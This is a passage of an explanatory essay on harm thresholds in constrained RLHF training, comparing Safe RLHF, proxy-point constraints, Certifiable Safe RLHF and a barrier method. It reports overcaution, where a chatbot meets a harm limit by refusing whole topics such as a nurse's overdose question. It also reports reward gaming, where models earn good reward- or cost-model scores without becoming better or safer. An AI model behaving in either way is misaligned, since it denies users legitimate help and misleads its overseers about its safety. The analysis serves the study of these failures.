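where y₁ is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the answers in order, and the other two place zero between safe and unsafe, as in Li and colleagues' method. A model trained on rankings alone classified only 55% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. With the labels, accuracy was 96% in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

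Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues instead limited the average cost over prompts and answers, J_C ≤ d (d has the opposite sign in their paper). They set d = 0 in the first round and d = −3 in the other two.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The 14 categories of harm | Researchers, in an earlier project |
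| Whether an answer is safe, and which of two is worse | Annotators |
| Which annotators to employ | A contractor, which kept 70 of about 200 candidates after checking them against the researchers' answer key |
| The prompts that the average covers | Researchers |
| The threshold d | Researchers |
| Which version of the trained model to keep | Researchers, using human ratings on a small test set |

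Annotators had to match the answer key at least 90% of the time, and the researchers rejected batches of labels that agreed with their own checks less than 90% of the time. The position of zero therefore largely reflects the researchers' view of what is safe.

### What a threshold of −3 allows

If we read σ(C) as the probability that an answer with cost C is unsafe, an answer with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance of being unsafe. But two sets of answers can both have an average cost of −3 and contain very different numbers of unsafe answers.

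| Costs of the answers | Average cost | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| All at −3 | −3 | 5% |
| 90% at −5, 10% at 15 | −3 | 11% |
| 75% at −8, 25% at 12 | −3 | 25% |

The scores have no lower bound, so extremely safe answers can make up for dangerous ones. The scale also changed between rounds because the researchers trained a new cost model each time and, from the second round, penalised large scores. If that penalty halved all the scores, a threshold of −3 would be as strict as −6 had been before.

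Harmful answers fell from 53.08% of the test set before training to 2.45% after the third round. Human raters also preferred the final model to Alpaca-7B, by margins equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The threshold's contribution to these large improvements is unclear because the researchers never varied d alone. When they tightened it, they also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, collected new labels and changed other training settings. Chittepu and colleagues' later test of five thresholds comes closest to isolating the threshold's effect.

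Dai and colleagues did compare the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight can do as well as a threshold, so the difference may come from gaps in the grid or from the way the multiplier changes during training. Its update is

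λ ← λ × exp(αλ(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. With α = 0.04 and a cost 2 above the threshold, λ rises from 1 to 1.083 in one step, but only from 0.1 to 0.1008. A multiplier that has shrunk during a long safe period therefore reacts about a hundred times more slowly to a new violation.

### Thresholds that guard against a faulty measure

Some thresholds in language-model training are meant to preserve the quality of answers and don't depend on tolerance for harm. A reward model only imitates human ratings, and a language model trained on it for too long can learn to earn high scores with answers that people dislike, such as very wordy ones. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the scores at which quality starts to fall as thresholds and call them proxy points.

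Moskovitz et al. (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and another measured whether the intent matched, for example whether both asked a question. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures, because human ratings would have been expensive. As each reward increased, quality rose up to a point, which they called the proxy point, and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, they also modeled quality as a function of both together, and it peaked at different reward values from the proxy points they had found for each reward separately.

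Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while making both rewards hit their thresholds exactly. This requires multipliers that can become negative, so that training lowers a reward that has risen above its threshold. Lowering the thresholds by 10% sped up early progress but reduced final quality, and raising them by 10% also gave worse results. A search algorithm could adjust the thresholds during a single training run, though it sometimes settled on a local optimum.

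An algorithm can find these thresholds because it has a separate measure of quality to maximise, but it has no such measure for how many harmful answers people should tolerate. Proxy points should also change when developers build a better reward model, whereas parents would have no reason to accept more harmful answers to their children because of that improvement.

A developer may need to consider both kinds of threshold. A stakeholder might ask for a very low average cost, but training towards it could teach the chatbot to get low scores from the cost model without becoming any safer. Dai and colleagues compared versions from different stages of training partly to avoid this. Before tightening d, a developer should check with new human labels that lower scores still mean fewer harmful answers.

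### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that rankings can distort a cost model. Five answers to one prompt have five safety labels but form ten pairs. Even if all five answers are safe, the rankings push up the cost of the worst one, and they claim this can move that cost above zero.

That can happen if each label counts only once, but the loss that Dai and colleagues give counts both answers' labels again in every pair. Suppose the worst safe answer has reached a cost of 0. In each pair that compares it with a better answer, the ranking pushes the worst safe answer's cost up with a gradient of at most 0.5, while its label pushes the cost down with a gradient of 0.5, so the cost can't rise above 0. A neural network can still misjudge a safe answer because it scores all answers with the same parameters, but the number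 of pairs doesn't make this inevitable.

They also complain that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words more than meaning. For example, it gave a high cost to a harmless answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues instead trained a version of LLaMA-2-7B on 2,500 prompts and answers labeled for safety but not ranked. Its score is a probability, so if the probabilities are accurate, the average score is the expected share of unsafe answers. The second pattern in the table above would score 0.11 instead of −3. A threshold of 0.05 on this scale is much easier to explain to a stakeholder.

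They then compared the two cost models on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot, with human experts as the reference.

| Cost model | Answers accepted | Safe according to experts | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |

About 91% of the answers each model accepted were safe. The new model accepted many more good answers, but also nine times as many unsafe ones, so the better choice depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless rejection. Oddly, the older cost model rejected 906 answers from a chatbot trained to satisfy it. Different prompts or a different cut-off may partly explain this.

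Certifiable Safe RLHF also replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, so training maximises

J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d).

The best policy within the limit, π*, pays no penalty. The policy π̂ that maximises the penalised objective must score at least as well, so

J_R(π̂) − λ × excess ≥ J_R(π*), and therefore excess ≤ (J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*))/λ.

If no two policies differ in reward by more than R, a penalty of λ = R/ε keeps the excess below ε. For the delivery robot, R = 7, so this rule gives λ = 70 to keep the excess below 0.1 incidents per 100 trips. But as with a cap on the multiplier, any λ above the shadow price is enough, and at d = 2 the shadow price is 1.67. Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment, so their value may be too low.

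The guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which neural-network training may not find. It also covers only the average learned cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, so "certifiable" doesn't mean each answer is safe.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their chatbot won 59% of the time against Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. Against two other methods, it won only 51% and 52% of the time on harmlessness. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, these answers were judged by the same cost model used to train their chatbot.

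### Staying within the limit during training

Primal-dual training often exceeds the limit before it settles. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to keep every version of the model within the limit, because people may have to evaluate or use these versions. The method needs no reward or cost model. Evaluators judge which of two answers is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single answer is acceptable. "Zeroth-order" means the method finds a direction for improvement by comparing the current model with slightly altered copies, which must also meet the limit.

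The method estimates an answer's margin below the threshold d from the share of evaluators who accept it. If 187 of 256 accept it, the share is 0.73 and the estimated margin is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Averaging these margins over many answers estimates d − J_C. The algorithm doesn't need d as an input, because the evaluators apply it when they accept or reject answers. As with pooled labels, lasting disagreement between evaluators would distort the estimate.

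Training then maximises

J_R + η log(d − J_C),

where η is a small constant. The logarithm falls steeply near the limit. Its slope means that η/(d − J_C) plays the role of the multiplier, and with η = 0.05 this is 0.06 at a margin of 0.89 and 2 at a margin of 0.025. For the delivery robot at d = 5, it reaches the correct multiplier of 1/3 at a margin of 0.15. The robot would settle at 4.85 incidents per 100 trips and earn 8.28 points per trip instead of 8.33. To allow for noisy judgements, the algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the margin and never lets one update use up more than half of it.

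Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They froze the model's 3 billion parameters and trained 8 added parameters. Helpfulness started at 2.39 on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Method | Versions over the limit | Smallest margin | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier method | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual baseline | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

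The standard error of these estimates was about 0.05, so the smallest margin is uncertain. Stronger evidence comes from a small artificial problem with three limits. The barrier method never exceeded a limit in ten runs of 2,000 steps, while about two-thirds of the baseline's versions exceeded at least one. The barrier method's final reward was 0.58 below the best possible reward of 5.31, compared with 0.08 below for the baseline.

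A developer who only cares about the final model may prefer the baseline, because its versions that met the limit averaged 2.86 for helpfulness. The barrier method is more useful when training involves real users. However, the evaluators in these experiments were simulated. In the language-model test, the Beaver-7B reward and cost models from Safe RLHF supplied the scores. Each run used about 157 million judgements, which would take people about 437,000 hours at ten seconds each.

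### What an average over prompts hides

About 27% of the prompts in the first round of Safe RLHF had nothing to do with safety. Suppose answers to these prompts have an average cost of −8. With d = 0, answers to the remaining prompts could average almost 3, well on the unsafe side. If prompts unrelated to safety made up 90% of the total, the rest could average 72. A threshold for a chatbot therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the prompts. The final rate of 2.45% came from a test set full of risky prompts, so it doesn't predict how often ordinary users would see a harmful answer.

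An average can also conceal differences between groups of users. If 2% of all answers are harmful, the rate could be 1% for 90% of users and 11% for the other 10%, who might write in a language with little training data. Setting a separate limit for each group would reveal this, as it did for the robot's districts.

But it is hard to guarantee many limits at once. Chen and colleagues prove that no margin falls below cη, where c is at most 1.5/(18m)^m for m limits. So c is at most 0.083 for one limit, about 0.00001 for three and less than 10⁻³³ for 14, the number of harm categories in Safe RLHF. Their experiment with three limits kept a margin of about 0.08, so the formula greatly underestimates the margin, but a developer with 14 limits would have to rely on testing instead of the proof.

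A label of "unsafe" covers both an insulting joke and instructions for making a weapon. PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF, also grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe. These grades would allow a separate limit for each level of severity.

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 2% |
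| Chatbot 2 | 120 | 50 | 30 | 2% |
| *Limit* | *None* | *50* | *1* | *2%* |

Both meet the overall limit, but the second has 30 times as many severe answers as allowed. As with the robot's injuries, checking a limit on a rare harm takes a long test. Here it takes about 30,000 answers without a severe one. Chen and colleagues took their prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF but used a single harmlessness score and one limit.

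Refusals are another way to satisfy a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe without helping the user. A chatbot could meet its threshold by refusing every question about drugs, including a nurse's question about an overdose. The helpfulness reward discourages this, but it is averaged across questions, so good answers about cooking can make up for useless ones about medicine. Some refusals are also unsafe. After the first round of training, Dai and colleagues' chatbot declined to name an ideal murder weapon and then described which knives and guns would suit.

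XSTest checks for needless refusals with 450 prompts, some dangerous and others harmless but containing alarming words. Pandit and colleagues' chatbot did only slightly better on it than Safe RLHF, with human judges crediting the chatbot with 225 proper answers to harmless prompts and Safe RLHF with 221. A developer could add a separate limit on needless refusals, say 5% of harmless prompts. This would serve the same purpose as the minimum level of service that Roy and colleagues needed to stop their agents from doing nothing.

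### Who set the limits

None of these four studies took its limit from the people harmful answers might affect. Dai and colleagues chose 0 and −3 themselves, and Chen and colleagues gave their simulated evaluators a limit that left the starting model with a margin of 0.89. Pandit and colleagues treated d as fixed in advance and decided that an answer is unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intention. Moskovitz and colleagues derived their thresholds from automatic measures of quality.

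Annotators came closest to having a say in the limit, but the Safe RLHF annotators judged individual answers by the researchers' standard. Nobody asked them how many unsafe answers a chatbot should be allowed to give. To find out what limit people want, a developer could train several versions with different limits and show parents, doctors or other affected people each version's rates of minor, moderate and severe harm and of needless refusals. These people could choose among the rates without knowing what a cost of −3 means.
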